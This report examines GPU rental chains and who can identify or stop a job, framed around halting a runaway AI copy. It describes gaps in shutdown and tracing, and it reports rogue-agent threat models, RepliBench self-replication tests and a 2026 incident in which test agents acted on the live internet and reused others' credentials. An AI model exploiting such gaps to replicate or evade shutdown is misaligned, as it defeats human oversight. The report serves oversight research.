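# GPU marketplaces, resellers and decentralized compute networks between hardware owner and user

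## Who stands between a GPU's owner and its user

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI models need this both during training and whenever someone uses them. The GPUs that suit AI are expensive and often scarce, so many companies rent them by the hour, month or year. In the simplest case, a cloud company owns the GPUs and a customer pays it to use them.

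Renting out a GPU often involves more than one company. The company that takes the customer's money may rent the GPUs from another company, or it may only run a website where other people offer theirs. An intermediary is any party between the machine and its final user that sells, matches or schedules GPU time. When a single cloud company provides the GPUs, it knows who its customer is and can switch off that customer's work. With intermediaries, one company may know who the customer is while another, sometimes in a different country, is able to switch off the work.

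### One chain, link by link

Suppose an investment fund buys thirty GPU servers. It does not want to run them, so it leases them to an operating company. A third firm owns the data centre that houses the servers and supplies the space, power and cooling. The operating company installs the software, holds the administrator passwords and responds when a machine fails, even at night. It lists the idle servers on a marketplace, where a reseller rents four and offers them under its own brand to a start-up that needs to run a coding assistant. The GPUs then process requests from the start-up's few thousand users.

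This example isn't based on a single real deal, but every link in the chain is ordinary. *GPUaaS*, a guide to GPU rental contracts from the law firm A&O Shearman, describes specialist financiers that buy GPUs and lease them to operators that don't want to own hardware that ages so fast. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a similar arrangement in which venture capital firms set up clusters for the start-ups in their portfolios and offer them cheap access in exchange for shares.

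The fund in the example owns the GPUs, so it is the hardware owner. The operating company is the host, which runs the machines and has administrator access to them. Very often one company is both owner and host. The data centre firm could cut the power, but it normally has no login on the servers and cannot tell what runs there. The start-up is the end customer, the party that decides what runs on the GPU. Its users only send requests to a program that the start-up chose. If the start-up instead let them upload and run their own programs, each of those users would be an end customer, and the chain would be one link longer. A job is one specific piece of work on the machines, such as one running copy of the model behind the coding assistant.

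### Who owns, who runs and who signs

Companies in this industry label themselves loosely, so for each one it helps to ask who owns the machines, who runs them and who signs the contract with the customer.

A direct operator owns the GPUs, maintains them and bills the customer. One practical sign of a direct operator is that the engineer who repairs a fault works for the company on the invoice, according to Higashi's *Direct, marketplace or reseller*, a buyer's guide from the GPU directory viabandwidth. A marketplace matches many independent hosts with renters and handles the payment. Higashi writes that the customer's contract is with the marketplace, while the machine stays with the host, and that the host can change from one booking to the next.

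A reseller buys capacity from another provider and sells it under its own contract. That provider can be a specialist GPU company as well as a hyperscaler, one of the giant general clouds such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, so Higashi's description, which mainly covers companies that repackage hyperscalers, is too narrow. For the SemiAnalysis ratings of GPU clouds, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) looked up who owned the internet addresses of the machines they rented. In numerous cases, the addresses of smaller providers' machines belonged to Oracle, Amazon or CoreWeave, itself a specialist GPU company.

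CoreWeave is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out GPUs and is a smaller cloud provider than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, limits the term to companies that rent out GPUs but offer no traditional cloud computing. Some neoclouds own their chips and others lease them, and Uptime Institute's *Neoclouds* (2025) calls the whole group "broker-dealers of AI infrastructure". Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on their GPU capacity in 2024, according to Patel and Nishball, so a hyperscaler's customer may be using hardware that the hyperscaler doesn't own.

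The term "aggregator" is even vaguer. Patel and Nishball group aggregators with brokers and platforms because none of them owns GPUs. Their aggregator is a marketplace like Amazon's, with many sellers. Their platform is closer to Shopify and gives GPU owners the software and help to sell under their own brand. A broker matches customers with owners and takes a cut, and the customer may never learn how large it is.

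In a token-based compute network, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company keeps) records the offers, rentals or payments, and hosts earn a crypto token. A lease is the recorded agreement that ties one renter's job to one host. There may be no company that signs up the customer in the usual way.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machine | Who runs it | Who signs the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
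| Direct operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Neocloud | The neocloud, a financier or another cloud | Usually the neocloud | The neocloud |
| Marketplace or aggregator | Many independent owners | Many independent hosts | Usually the marketplace |
| Reseller | Another provider, or whoever leases to it | The other provider | The reseller |
| Token-based compute network | Many independent owners | Many independent hosts | Often no company; the ledger holds a lease |

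Some companies fit more than one row. Higashi notes that some direct operators resell hyperscaler capacity when their own runs out, and some marketplaces keep a small fleet of their own. He also considers a company that offers only software on top of someone else's machines to be a reseller, whatever it calls itself.

### How many companies there are

SemiAnalysis was tracking 124 GPU cloud providers in October 2024. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, the latest edition of its ratings (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), puts the number at 323 in September 2026, up from 209 ten months earlier. Some of that growth may come from a wider search rather than new companies.

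The number of intermediaries is uncertain. viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026) lists 588 operators as of July 2026 and classes 375 as direct operators, 76 (13%) as resellers and 32 (5%) as marketplaces, with 105 not yet labeled. Its separate classification by kind of business includes 53 marketplaces and 30 distributed networks that pool GPUs across many locations. The other 21 marketplaces presumably have a different label, or none, in the first classification.

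These shares are uncertain. On another page, viabandwidth counts 1,009 operators, but it had verified the type of only 160. The July report also states that 431 of the 588 sell capacity that "sits on capacity somewhere else", because only 157 run their own network. But the report classes 218 of those 431 as direct operators, and a company can own its GPUs while using another firm's internet addresses. The directory earns money by telling real operators from middlemen, which gives it a reason to see many middlemen. Probably at least a sixth of the sellers are resellers or marketplaces, and possibly many more.

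The number of providers is a poor guide to where the chips are, though. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), the first edition of the SemiAnalysis ratings, reviewed 26 providers and estimated that they covered about 90% of the rental market by GPU volume. Some 140 other providers shared the remaining tenth or so. That remainder is a minor gap for anyone monitoring the training of the largest models, but it is more than enough capacity to run a single copy of a model, as the hardware figures below show.

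### Containers, virtual machines, bare metal and the control plane

What the customer receives for the money also varies, and this affects how precisely anybody else can stop the work.

A container packages a program with the files it needs. Several containers can share one machine and operating system, and the host's administrator can list them and kill one without stopping the others. In *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried the marketplace of that name and got a container on a machine in Czechia. The site listed the machine's country but not the company that ran it.

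A virtual machine is a whole computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. The host can pause or delete it from outside without logging in to it. Virtual machines also isolate customers from one another better than containers do. Patel and colleagues warn against putting several customers on one server separated only by containers, because new flaws that let a program break out of its container were turning up almost every month. An attacker who broke out might reach other customers' data or other servers, so stopping the container where the attack began may not end it.

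Bare metal means the customer gets the entire physical server, with no layer of the host's software underneath. The host has little fine control, but it can cut the network connection or the power, or wipe the machine. It does this through a separate management network, which Patel and Nishball describe as a standard part of a GPU cluster. This network connects to a small controller on each server's circuit board, which the operator uses to read temperatures and reinstall the operating system. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave and Oracle favour bare metal, while Nebius and Crusoe, two other neoclouds, use lightweight virtual machines.

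The control plane is the software a platform uses to create, monitor and delete jobs, possibly on machines that belong to others. One example is Slurm, a widely used scheduler for large clusters. One of its programs decides which jobs run on which servers, and another keeps a database of who ran what. That database records users by their account name on the cluster, which may not identify a person. One control plane can also run on top of another. At Nebius, Slurm runs on Kubernetes (a system that starts and supervises containers across many machines), which runs on virtual machines, which run on another Kubernetes layer. The same work is a Slurm job at the top layer and a virtual machine at the bottom, so a request to "stop the job" has to reach someone who knows which of the two it means.

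### Two questions with different answers

A company that owns, runs and rents out its own GPUs can both identify the customer behind a job and halt that job alone. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases a proposal for AI regulation on these two abilities. It proposes that compute providers keep records linking the use of computing power to real people and organisations, and in some cases act as enforcers by restricting a customer's access or disabling a system that has become uncontrollable. The paper notes that a provider has at least billing information and some basic technical data about how its hardware is being used.

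In the chain with the start-up, no single intermediary has all of this information and control. Each intermediary knows the parties it has contracts with and exchanges payments with. The reseller knows the start-up because it bills it, the marketplace knows the reseller, and the host knows the marketplace. Neither the marketplace nor the host needs to know more to get paid. The ability to stop a job depends on who has administrator access and who runs the control plane. The host can kill the container but does not know whose it is. The reseller does, but may have to go through the marketplace's software to kill it. The start-up could answer both questions about its own job, but someone would first have to know to ask it.

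Some intermediaries disclose more than others. Shadeform, a marketplace that owns no GPUs, tells renters which company hosts each machine, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel's review, *Shadeform*. This disclosure does not give the host the renter's name.

### When nobody upstream can switch it off

This division of knowledge is usually a nuisance for accountants and compliance officers. It becomes a safety problem if an AI system gets out of control and, for example, attacks other computers or copies itself between machines while its operators try to shut it down.

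A laboratory that keeps its model to itself can shut it down, because the model runs on the laboratory's own machines or under its own cloud account. The developer of an open model has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and cannot recall downloaded copies. If such a copy runs on rented GPUs, only somebody in the chain can stop it: the renter, an intermediary, the host or, as a last resort, the owner or the data centre. The renter may be unwilling, or may be an AI agent that opened the account with stolen card details. A closed model with stolen weights would be in the same position. Open models trail the best closed ones in ability, but each new release makes a more capable model available to anyone with a rented server.

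Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the worry more specific in a post on 1 September 2026, which Nanos and colleagues reprint. He wrote that neoclouds have weak cybersecurity, and that the next time AI agents successfully go rogue, they will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. This is one well-informed person's prediction, and it concerns a break-in rather than a rental. After a break-in, there may be no customer to name, or the account may be in a victim's name, so the response then depends on who can still halt the job.

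The minimum hardware needed to run a copy of a large AI model depends on memory. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı*, a Turkish news report on speed tests by Nvidia. Nvidia used a rack of 72 GPUs to measure throughput, but one copy can run on far fewer. In a common compressed format each parameter takes half a byte, so the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which hold 192 gigabytes each, has about 1.5 terabytes, just enough for the weights and a little working memory. The older H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the same model needs at least 18 of them, or three servers of eight. At a full byte per parameter, these figures roughly double.

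One copy of a strong open model of 2026 needs between 8 and 40 GPUs. In July, 191 of the operators in viabandwidth's directory offered the B200 and 339 offered the H100, though the directory does not check how many they have. Heim and colleagues propose oversight of customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Patel and Nishball priced an eight-GPU H100 server at about $270,000 in 2024, so buying three of them, with 24 GPUs in total, would have cost less than a million dollars. Their example of a young neocloud's cluster has 128 such servers. A host that could only shut down the whole cluster would probably hesitate to cut off the users of the other 125 servers to stop a user of three.

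A company able to stop a runaway model would also have to learn about the problem. Someone under attack from the model may have only an internet address to go on. Looking up that address identifies the network's owner, but only 157 of the 588 sellers run their own network, so the first company contacted will often not know the customer.

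## Who holds the customer's name, who can see the job and who can stop it

Suppose a hospital's security staff notice somebody trying to break into their network from a server in the example chain from the fund to the start-up. They want to know who is responsible, and they want the attack to stop. An identity record connects an account to a person or company. A view of the job shows what the machine is doing. A means of halting, such as a delete command or a power switch, ends the work.

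Arguments for overseeing AI through cloud companies tend to assume a direct operator that holds the customer's name, can see the job and can stop it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, compares renting out computing power with exporting chips. A chip seller can check the first buyer but has no control over later owners or what they run. A cloud provider can check each user, measure how much computing power they use and cut off their access at any time. This is a good argument, but it treats the provider as one party.

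### What each identifier proves

Most accounts start with an email address. The platform sends a link to the address, and a click on it shows that whoever opened the account could read that mailbox at that moment, but not who they were. The mail company may have a phone number and login records, so the address is mainly a lead to another firm's files. It also lets the platform warn the customer, which is useful if an intruder has taken over an honest customer's account.

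A payment card is better evidence because a bank normally checked somebody's identity before issuing it. A successful payment shows that someone entered valid card details and the bank approved the charge. Some banks also ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase in an app. A payment processor handles the full card number, so the GPU seller usually stores only the last few digits and a reference code. The bank has the cardholder's verified name, but if a thief used the card, that name is the victim's.

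A company registration proves that a company with a certain name and number exists. Anyone can look up these details in the public register, usually along with the company's address and directors, so quoting them does not prove that the person opening the account works for the company. The seller can ask a listed director to confirm the order, but the directors may be acting for a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the beneficial owner. They suggest this for very large customers, and sellers are unlikely to do it for someone who rents eight GPUs for an afternoon.

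The best single link to a person is a verified identity document, such as a passport that a specialist firm has compared with a live image of its holder. The specialist often keeps the images while the GPU seller stores the result and a reference number, so the seller does not have to protect passport scans. But the check only shows who was in front of the camera at the time. The account holder may later share the login with colleagues or have it stolen. Heim and Egan envisage continuous verification of users, which would narrow this gap but bother every legitimate customer more often.

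A crypto wallet is essentially a secret key with a matching public address. The customer proves control of the wallet with a digital signature that requires the secret key. The signature is extremely strong proof of control, but it contains no name, and several people or a program can use the same key. The blockchain keeps a public record of the wallet's payments, so an investigator can sometimes trace the money back to an exchange, a company that sells crypto for ordinary currency. The exchange may have checked the buyer's identity.

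The GPU seller often has only a reference that can be traced to the customer's name, which is held by a bank, a verification firm or an exchange. Those firms will generally release the name to a court or the police, but a host with an urgent problem can't get it just by calling them. Legal duties to check identity vary by country and type of seller, so in some cases nobody may have a verified name.

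Cloud companies do collect a good deal of other information. Heim and colleagues listed what the industry typically records, drawing on the privacy policies of six large and small providers and on conversations with companies. The list includes phone numbers, tax identifiers, bank details, and the location, language and device type of whoever logs in. They warn that customers could falsify much of this information. Customers can hardly alter the billing records, which show what hardware they rented and for how many hours, so a provider tends to have better evidence of what it rented out than of the customer's identity.

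### From a machine to a person

Naming the customer behind an attack means joining several records. The hospital has an internet address and a time, say 14:32 on a Tuesday. Somebody has to work out which server was using that address then. If several servers shared the address, the hospital also needs to supply the port number, which distinguishes their connections, and its clock has to agree closely with the host's. The next record shows which container or virtual machine was running on that server at the time, and under what job number. The job number leads to an account, and then to whatever identity record exists.

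A direct operator keeps all of these records itself and can search them together. In the longer chain, the operating company can trace the address to a server, then to a container, and finally to the marketplace's account. The marketplace has its own number for the same rental, filed under the reseller's account. The reseller has an order number, and only that order identifies the start-up. To trace the rental through the chain, each company therefore needs to have recorded its neighbour's number next to its own. If the operating company can give the marketplace only a server name and a time, the marketplace has to work out which rental it was, and may get it wrong if it moved customers between machines that day.

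Pooling makes customers even harder to trace. Suppose a reseller rents a server for a month and divides it among eight customers who come and go by the hour. The host's records show a single month-long job, so the exact time of an attack no longer helps it work out which customer was responsible. Only the reseller's internal logs can identify the customer. If the reseller deletes those logs after a week or goes out of business, the customer can no longer be identified. Heim and colleagues argue for a legal duty on computing providers to keep relevant records, partly because malicious customers may keep none themselves.

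If each of four companies could find the right entry 90% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, the complete join would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is an invented figure, but even small failure rates compound, and a longer chain makes a complete join less likely.

Sometimes the police have a customer's name and want to find all of that customer's jobs. This is harder than tracing a job to a name, because the customer may have rented from several unconnected sellers and no single company has the full list. Heim and Egan discuss a related problem, in which customers split a large project among providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It would help here only if both companies had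 recorded the customer under the same verified identity, since two different email addresses for one person would not match.

### What the host can read and what it can stop

How much a host can see depends mainly on whether it rents out a container, a virtual machine or bare metal. An administrator may also be technically able to read more than the company allows. Heim and colleagues note that computing providers do not look at customers' data without permission, unless the law requires it or it is necessary to keep the cluster healthy.

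A container gives the customer the least privacy. The host's administrator can list the programs inside it, open its files and copy its memory, including a model's weights and the text users send to the model. Encrypting the network traffic doesn't prevent this, because the program must decrypt messages before processing them. A marketplace that manages the container remotely normally sees much less, perhaps whether the container is running, how busy the GPU is and how many hours to bill.

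Killing the container leaves neighbouring containers running, but it doesn't always end the job. Kubernetes and similar systems restart containers that stop unexpectedly, on another server if necessary, because an unexpected stop usually means a fault. To end the job, somebody has to delete it in the control plane. If that control plane belongs to the marketplace or the reseller, the job may restart each time the host kills the container.

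Ordinary management software shows the host how many processor cores a virtual machine has, its memory and its network traffic, but not the programs running inside it. The host can copy the memory or disk and search the copy, but this takes more skill than listing the programs in a container. If the host assigns whole GPUs to the virtual machine, which is common for AI work, its own tools for monitoring those GPUs generally stop working because the customer's system now controls them.

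When the host pauses a virtual machine, its processor cores freeze, the GPU finishes the calculations it has already received and then waits, and the memory remains available to investigators. Deleting the virtual machine normally destroys that memory. Either action stops everything running inside it, including jobs unrelated to the complaint, but neighbouring virtual machines keep running.

On bare metal, the host has no convenient way to list programs or copy memory, though it can still measure the server's power draw and its traffic at the network switch. Stopping the job means stopping the whole server, which harms no other customer if the server has only one tenant. But if that tenant is a reseller with eight customers on one GPU each, the host's only customer of record is the reseller, and the host would have to stop all eight customers' jobs to be sure of stopping the right one. The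 reseller, which runs the containers, could stop that job alone.

A job can also run across several servers. If a copy of Kimi K3 is spread over three H100 servers, each holds part of the weights, so turning off one normally breaks the copy. If there is a second complete copy on other servers, the host has to find and stop it separately.

A host that can't look inside a job can still learn something from outside measurements. Heim and colleagues think providers could recognise large training runs from patterns in power use, GPU activity and traffic between servers. They cite a classifier, trained on data from more than 3,000 AI jobs at MIT, that distinguished ten types of model architecture with 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, a host would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware,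 so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify.

These methods are much less useful against a single runaway copy than against a secret training run. At best, they would show that a server is running a language model that answers requests, which is equally true of the start-up's coding assistant. Measuring computing power doesn't help much either. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 34% of that rate, the utilisation Heim and colleagues assume for training, the 24 chips in three servers would need almost 400 years to reach the threshold. Observation from outside the server can support a victim's complaint, but it is unlikely to identify such a copy without one.

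### Does confidential computing prevent a shutdown?

Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect a job's memory from the host. Heim and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel among the chips that offer it. The processor creates a key that never leaves the chip and uses it to encrypt what the virtual machine writes to memory, so an administrator who copies this memory gets only scrambled data. When the machine starts, the chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The customer checks this signature, a step called attestation, before sending any secrets, such as model weights.

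A host that can't get into an encrypted virtual machine can still stop it. The machine depends on the host for electricity, processor time, memory, storage and a network connection. The host's hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, controls when each one runs, and if it stops scheduling the encrypted one, that machine freezes. AMD's and Intel's designs are meant to keep the contents secret and to detect tampering, but they don't guarantee that the host will keep the machine running.

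With confidential computing, the host can still stop a job, but the decision is harder. The host cannot open the virtual machine to check whether the hospital's complaint is justified, and it can't stop one program inside without stopping the rest. If it pauses the machine, the preserved memory is unreadable without the customer's cooperation. A host that fears a claim for damages from an innocent customer may well wait for better evidence while the job continues.

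The same technology could also provide better evidence. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might use it to prove, for example, that a model got a particular result on a safety test, without revealing the weights or the data. As of 2024, such methods were still unproven in everyday operation. A customer with something to hide wouldn't volunteer for them, so a host that wanted such proof would have to require it as a condition of the rental.

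### The means of halting, party by party

Deleting the job is the most precise way to stop it. The host can do this on the machine itself. A marketplace or reseller can do it remotely if it runs a control plane with a working connection to that machine. The end customer can also delete its own job, and if the customer is an honest company that has lost control of its software, asking the customer to do so may be simplest.

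Suspending an account affects everything under it. If the reseller suspends the start-up, only the start-up's jobs stop. If the marketplace suspends the reseller, all the customers the reseller serves through that marketplace may lose their GPUs. On some platforms, suspension only blocks new jobs, so somebody must also delete the running ones. Heim and colleagues consider suspension highly feasible, and providers use it widely. But Heim and colleagues consider it impossible at present to stop a particular model wherever it appears without looking at customers' code or data. If copies of one model are running under five unrelated accounts, suspending one account leaves four copies running, and the provider may not know they exist.

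Cutting the network leaves the job running but prevents it from attacking the hospital, receiving instructions or copying itself elsewhere. The cut has to include connections to neighbouring servers. The host can usually do this for one virtual machine or server, while the data centre, or the carrier that supplies its internet connection, may only be able to block an address or a whole line, which can affect many customers. Cutting the network is a sensible first step when the evidence is incomplete, because the host can easily reverse it. It may also lock out a marketplace that manages the job over the same connection, in which case only the host can take any further action.

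Cutting the power stops a job whatever the software is doing. The host can turn off a server through its management controller, and the data centre can turn off a socket or a whole rack. Every job on the affected machines ends and loses its unsaved work. Data centre staff need to know which rack to turn off, which they can't learn from an internet address. The hardware owner, if it is not the host, usually has no direct way to stop a job. The fund in the example can threaten to end the lease and take its servers back, but that would probably be too slow to help the hospital that afternoon.

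Cutting off payment is the most indirect way to stop a job. A bank can refuse the next charge, and a payment processor can drop the customer, but the job continues until the GPU seller notices the missed payment and stops it. A customer with prepaid credit or a monthly invoice may be able to do a lot of damage before a payment is due.

Heim and colleagues also mention milder responses, such as slowing a job or reducing the hardware available to it while the provider investigates. These suit a dispute over paperwork better than an attack in progress.

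Any of these controls can fail, even inside one organisation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's news summary, reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026 and the model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. The summary gives no cause, so it is hard to draw a technical lesson, but the failure is a good reason to have a second, independent control. A chain of intermediaries has an advantage here because several companies each have some way to intervene, though they still need to agree on which machine and which job they mean.

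### When the account holder is a software agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, browsing websites and buying services. Some companies may give an agent a cloud account and a budget so that it can rent GPUs. The company is still the end customer, and the identity record leads to it, but its staff may not know what the agent has rented. The contact person might have to ask the agent or check its logs. The safest response is to delete the job and withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys.

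If an agent opens an account that no person or company authorised, the seller can correctly trace a machine to that account and still find nobody responsible. A program can read a mailbox and sign with a wallet key, so an email address or wallet doesn't show that a human is involved. A card or document may lead to a real person who knows nothing about the account. The host can still delete a job using only its job number. A name matters later, when the seller wants to find the customer's other jobs, refuse a new account or hold somebody liable.

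In a footnote to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) anticipated this possibility. They imagined an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, seeking more computing power to copy itself, and argued that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But the scheme in the main text applies only to customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, and an agent that rents one server would be far below that threshold. In a later comment, they recommended watching smaller customers too, mostly through regional totals that providers would report every six months, but a single rogue rental would not stand out in those totals. A check that could catch it would have to cover small customers as well, which would mean much more work for sellers and less privacy for millions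 of harmless users.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure the abilities an AI agent would need to rent its own GPUs. Its test suite, RepliBench, covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing resources, starting a copy on them and keeping that copy running. On 11 of the suite's 20 tests, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. In AISI's results for the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing resources and money but struggled to start copies and to keep access to the machines.

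These tests are simplified, and parts of them use simulated services. In its December 2025 report, AISI considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without being noticed. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself, or that it would try to do so unprompted. But the figures predate the models of 2026, and the models were already strongest at the step that involves a GPU seller, so identity checks at sign-up are a weaker barrier than they would be if models found that step hard. The models' trouble keeping access is more encouraging, because it suggests that a quick shutdown could still work.

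A more recent incident shows that agents can also confuse the records. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes how one agent created several online identities, and how agents in later runs found and reused account credentials that another had left behind. The four kinds of behaviour in the article do not include renting GPUs. But if agents did the same with cloud accounts, several agents could use one account in succession and one agent could be behind several accounts, so a seller that suspended one account could not assume it had stopped all the activity.

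The table below assumes that a different company fills each role. A company that fills two roles has the information and controls listed in both rows.

| Party | Customer's name | View of the job | Means of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware owner | Usually only the host's | Usually none | Ending the host's lease |
| Data centre | Usually only the host's or owner's | Power draw, perhaps network traffic | Cutting power or network, often for a whole rack |
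| Host | Its direct customer's, often an intermediary | Full for containers; possible with effort for virtual machines; outside measurements for bare metal and confidential computing | Deleting or pausing the job, cutting the network or power; whole server only on bare metal |
| Marketplace | The renter's, who may be a reseller | Job status, GPU use and hours | Deleting the job through its control plane, suspending the renter |
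| Reseller | The end customer's, as far as it checked | Billing data; much more if it runs the containers itself | Deleting the job through its own or its supplier's control plane, suspending the customer |
| Bank or payment processor | The card or account holder's | None | Refusing further payments |
| Developer of an open model | None | None | None |
| End customer | Its own | Full | Deleting its own job |

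## Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces

A host on a peer-to-peer marketplace may be a data centre with hundreds of servers or a person with a gaming PC at home. Vast.ai accepts both. It publishes detailed instructions for hosts and renters, so anyone can follow each step of a rental and see what each side learns about the other.

### One rental on Vast.ai

A host on Vast.ai opens an account just for hosting and accepts a hosting agreement. The host then installs Ubuntu Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's software, and opens network ports so that renters can connect. Vast.ai tells hosts to turn off automatic updates because a new driver could interrupt a renter's job. After setup, Vast.ai can see what hardware the machine has and whether it stays online, and can start and stop containers on it.

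Vast.ai knows more about some hosts than others. For its data centre partners, it compiles documents on who owns the business and where the money comes from, according to the company's page *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. Other hosts can earn a "verified" label through a process that Vast.ai describes in *Understanding Verification* as fully automated and based on the machine's reliability and performance. The label shows renters that the machine works well, but not who runs it. Vast.ai presumably has at least these hosts' payment details, since it pays them.

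Renters also open an account. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the data the company may collect from users, including name, postal address, email address, phone number, payment card details and IP address. Identity documents are not on the list. Nanos and colleagues found that renters could also pay with crypto through Coinbase or Crypto.com.

The person who pays for credit on Vast.ai may not be the person who rents the GPU. *Vast.ai Documentation* lists one command that transfers credit to another user's account and another that creates subaccounts. An investigator who starts with a payment may therefore have to follow the credit through several accounts. Vast.ai is well placed to do this because it has information that hosts cannot access. Its privacy policy says that it may examine personal details to find people who use several accounts, and that it keeps a history of changes to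 those details.

The renter then searches more than 10,000 listings and chooses a machine by hardware, price and country. A program can do the same, because Vast.ai provides commands to search and accept offers. An AI agent with the access key to a funded account could rent a GPU without opening the website.

Accepting an offer creates a rental contract that fixes the price, the hardware and the end date, and the host cannot change any of them afterwards. Vast.ai has told hosts that this contract is between host and client, so a host owes a service to someone whose name it probably doesn't know. The renter pays by the second and can delete the job at any time, but the host has to keep the machine available until the end date. If two renters on the same machine have contracts ending on 31 March and 30 June, the host is committed until 30 June.

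Next, a container starts on the host's machine. The renter can use Vast.ai's control plane to restart, rebuild or destroy the container, fetch its logs, or run a limited set of commands in it. When the renter asks for a restart, Vast.ai's system runs the stop and start commands on the host's machine. The host, as the machine's administrator, can bypass the control plane and inspect or kill the container. Vast.ai now also offers virtual machines.

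Vast.ai is fairly open about what hosts can see. In its *Security FAQ*, it tells renters that protection from providers "varies significantly" and advises them to encrypt stored data and keep passwords out of their containers. It also argues that hosts have little reason to snoop, because they have spent time building trust and would struggle to find anything valuable. That may well be true of most hosts, but a lack of motive is not a technical barrier. This weak privacy is useful to a host trying to check a complaint about an attack.

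Vast.ai takes the renter's payment and pays the host. The host can see what each machine has earned, and the renter gets a bill from Vast.ai, so they don't learn each other's identity through the payment either.

### The renter may not know the host

When Nanos and colleagues tested Vast.ai for SemiAnalysis, they looked up the internet address of their machine in Czechia to find out who ran it. The address suggested E-Infra or Zoner Cloud, but they could not confirm either. Vast.ai gives data centres ID numbers, so a renter can return to a good one or avoid a bad one without learning its name. The Secure Cloud filter limits the search to vetted data centres but doesn't reveal their names.

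This was one machine, and another host might have been easier to identify from its address. But Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai generally shows renters nothing about the provider beyond its country. They rated Vast.ai Bronze, the lowest tier they still recommend directly, and would have liked to know more about the companies behind the machines.

Not knowing the host's identity becomes a problem when an honest renter loses control of a job. Suppose an intruder takes over the start-up's account and changes the password. The start-up can no longer delete the job itself, and it can't ask the host to unplug the network cable because it doesn't know who the host is, so it has to go through Vast.ai.

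If the intruder has stolen only an access key, the start-up can still log in. In this case, Vast.ai's security advice is to delete the key, create a new one, check the bill for unauthorised use and contact support. The advice doesn't mention destroying containers the thief has already started, which is important because deleting the key prevents new commands but probably leaves those containers running.

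European data protection law may give renters a slow way to learn a host's name. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* covers customers' personal data and the subprocessors, which are other companies that process that data on Vast.ai's behalf. Vast.ai must have a written contract with each subprocessor and must give the customer a list of newly engaged ones on reasonable request. A host that runs a renter's container would seem to be a subprocessor. But the list need not include subprocessors that Vast.ai already used when the agreement began. The agreement also sets no deadline for providing the list, so a renter might use it to plan ahead but probably not during an attack.

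### Why a host may hesitate

In its instructions, Vast.ai treats an interruption as the host's fault. It tells hosts to wait until every rental on a machine has ended or nothing is running before doing maintenance. Taking the machine off the market stops new rentals but doesn't end existing ones. Vast.ai also has no established way for hosts to message clients, so a host can't simply report that it has fixed a problem or ask about a job it suspects has been hijacked.

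Each machine has a reliability score, which falls if the machine loses its connection, a renter's container fails to start, or the machine restarts during a rental. According to Vast.ai's *Verification stages*, the score starts low on a new machine and grows the longer it stays online, so a host with a good record stands to lose months of work. A lower score alone doesn't remove the machine's verified label, but an active error does until the host clears it.

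These rules discourage hosts from interrupting long jobs. Without some penalty, a host might end a three-week training run when GPU prices rise or when they want to play a new game, so strangers' machines would be suitable only for short jobs.

The penalty doesn't depend much on why the job stopped, so the scoring software may treat a host that kills an attacker's container like one with a bad power supply. The host may be able to explain afterwards, but its score has already fallen. Stopping the attack benefits the hospital, which the host has never heard of. If the complaint is wrong, the host has also broken its promise to an innocent customer. The host loses nothing by waiting for somebody else to decide, at least until the police or its internet provider get involved.

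I wouldn't expect this to stop a host with clear evidence of a serious crime, since a reliability score can recover.

 Most complaints are less clear, though, and in those cases the rules give a host good reasons to wait.

### Exceptions for illegal use and emergencies

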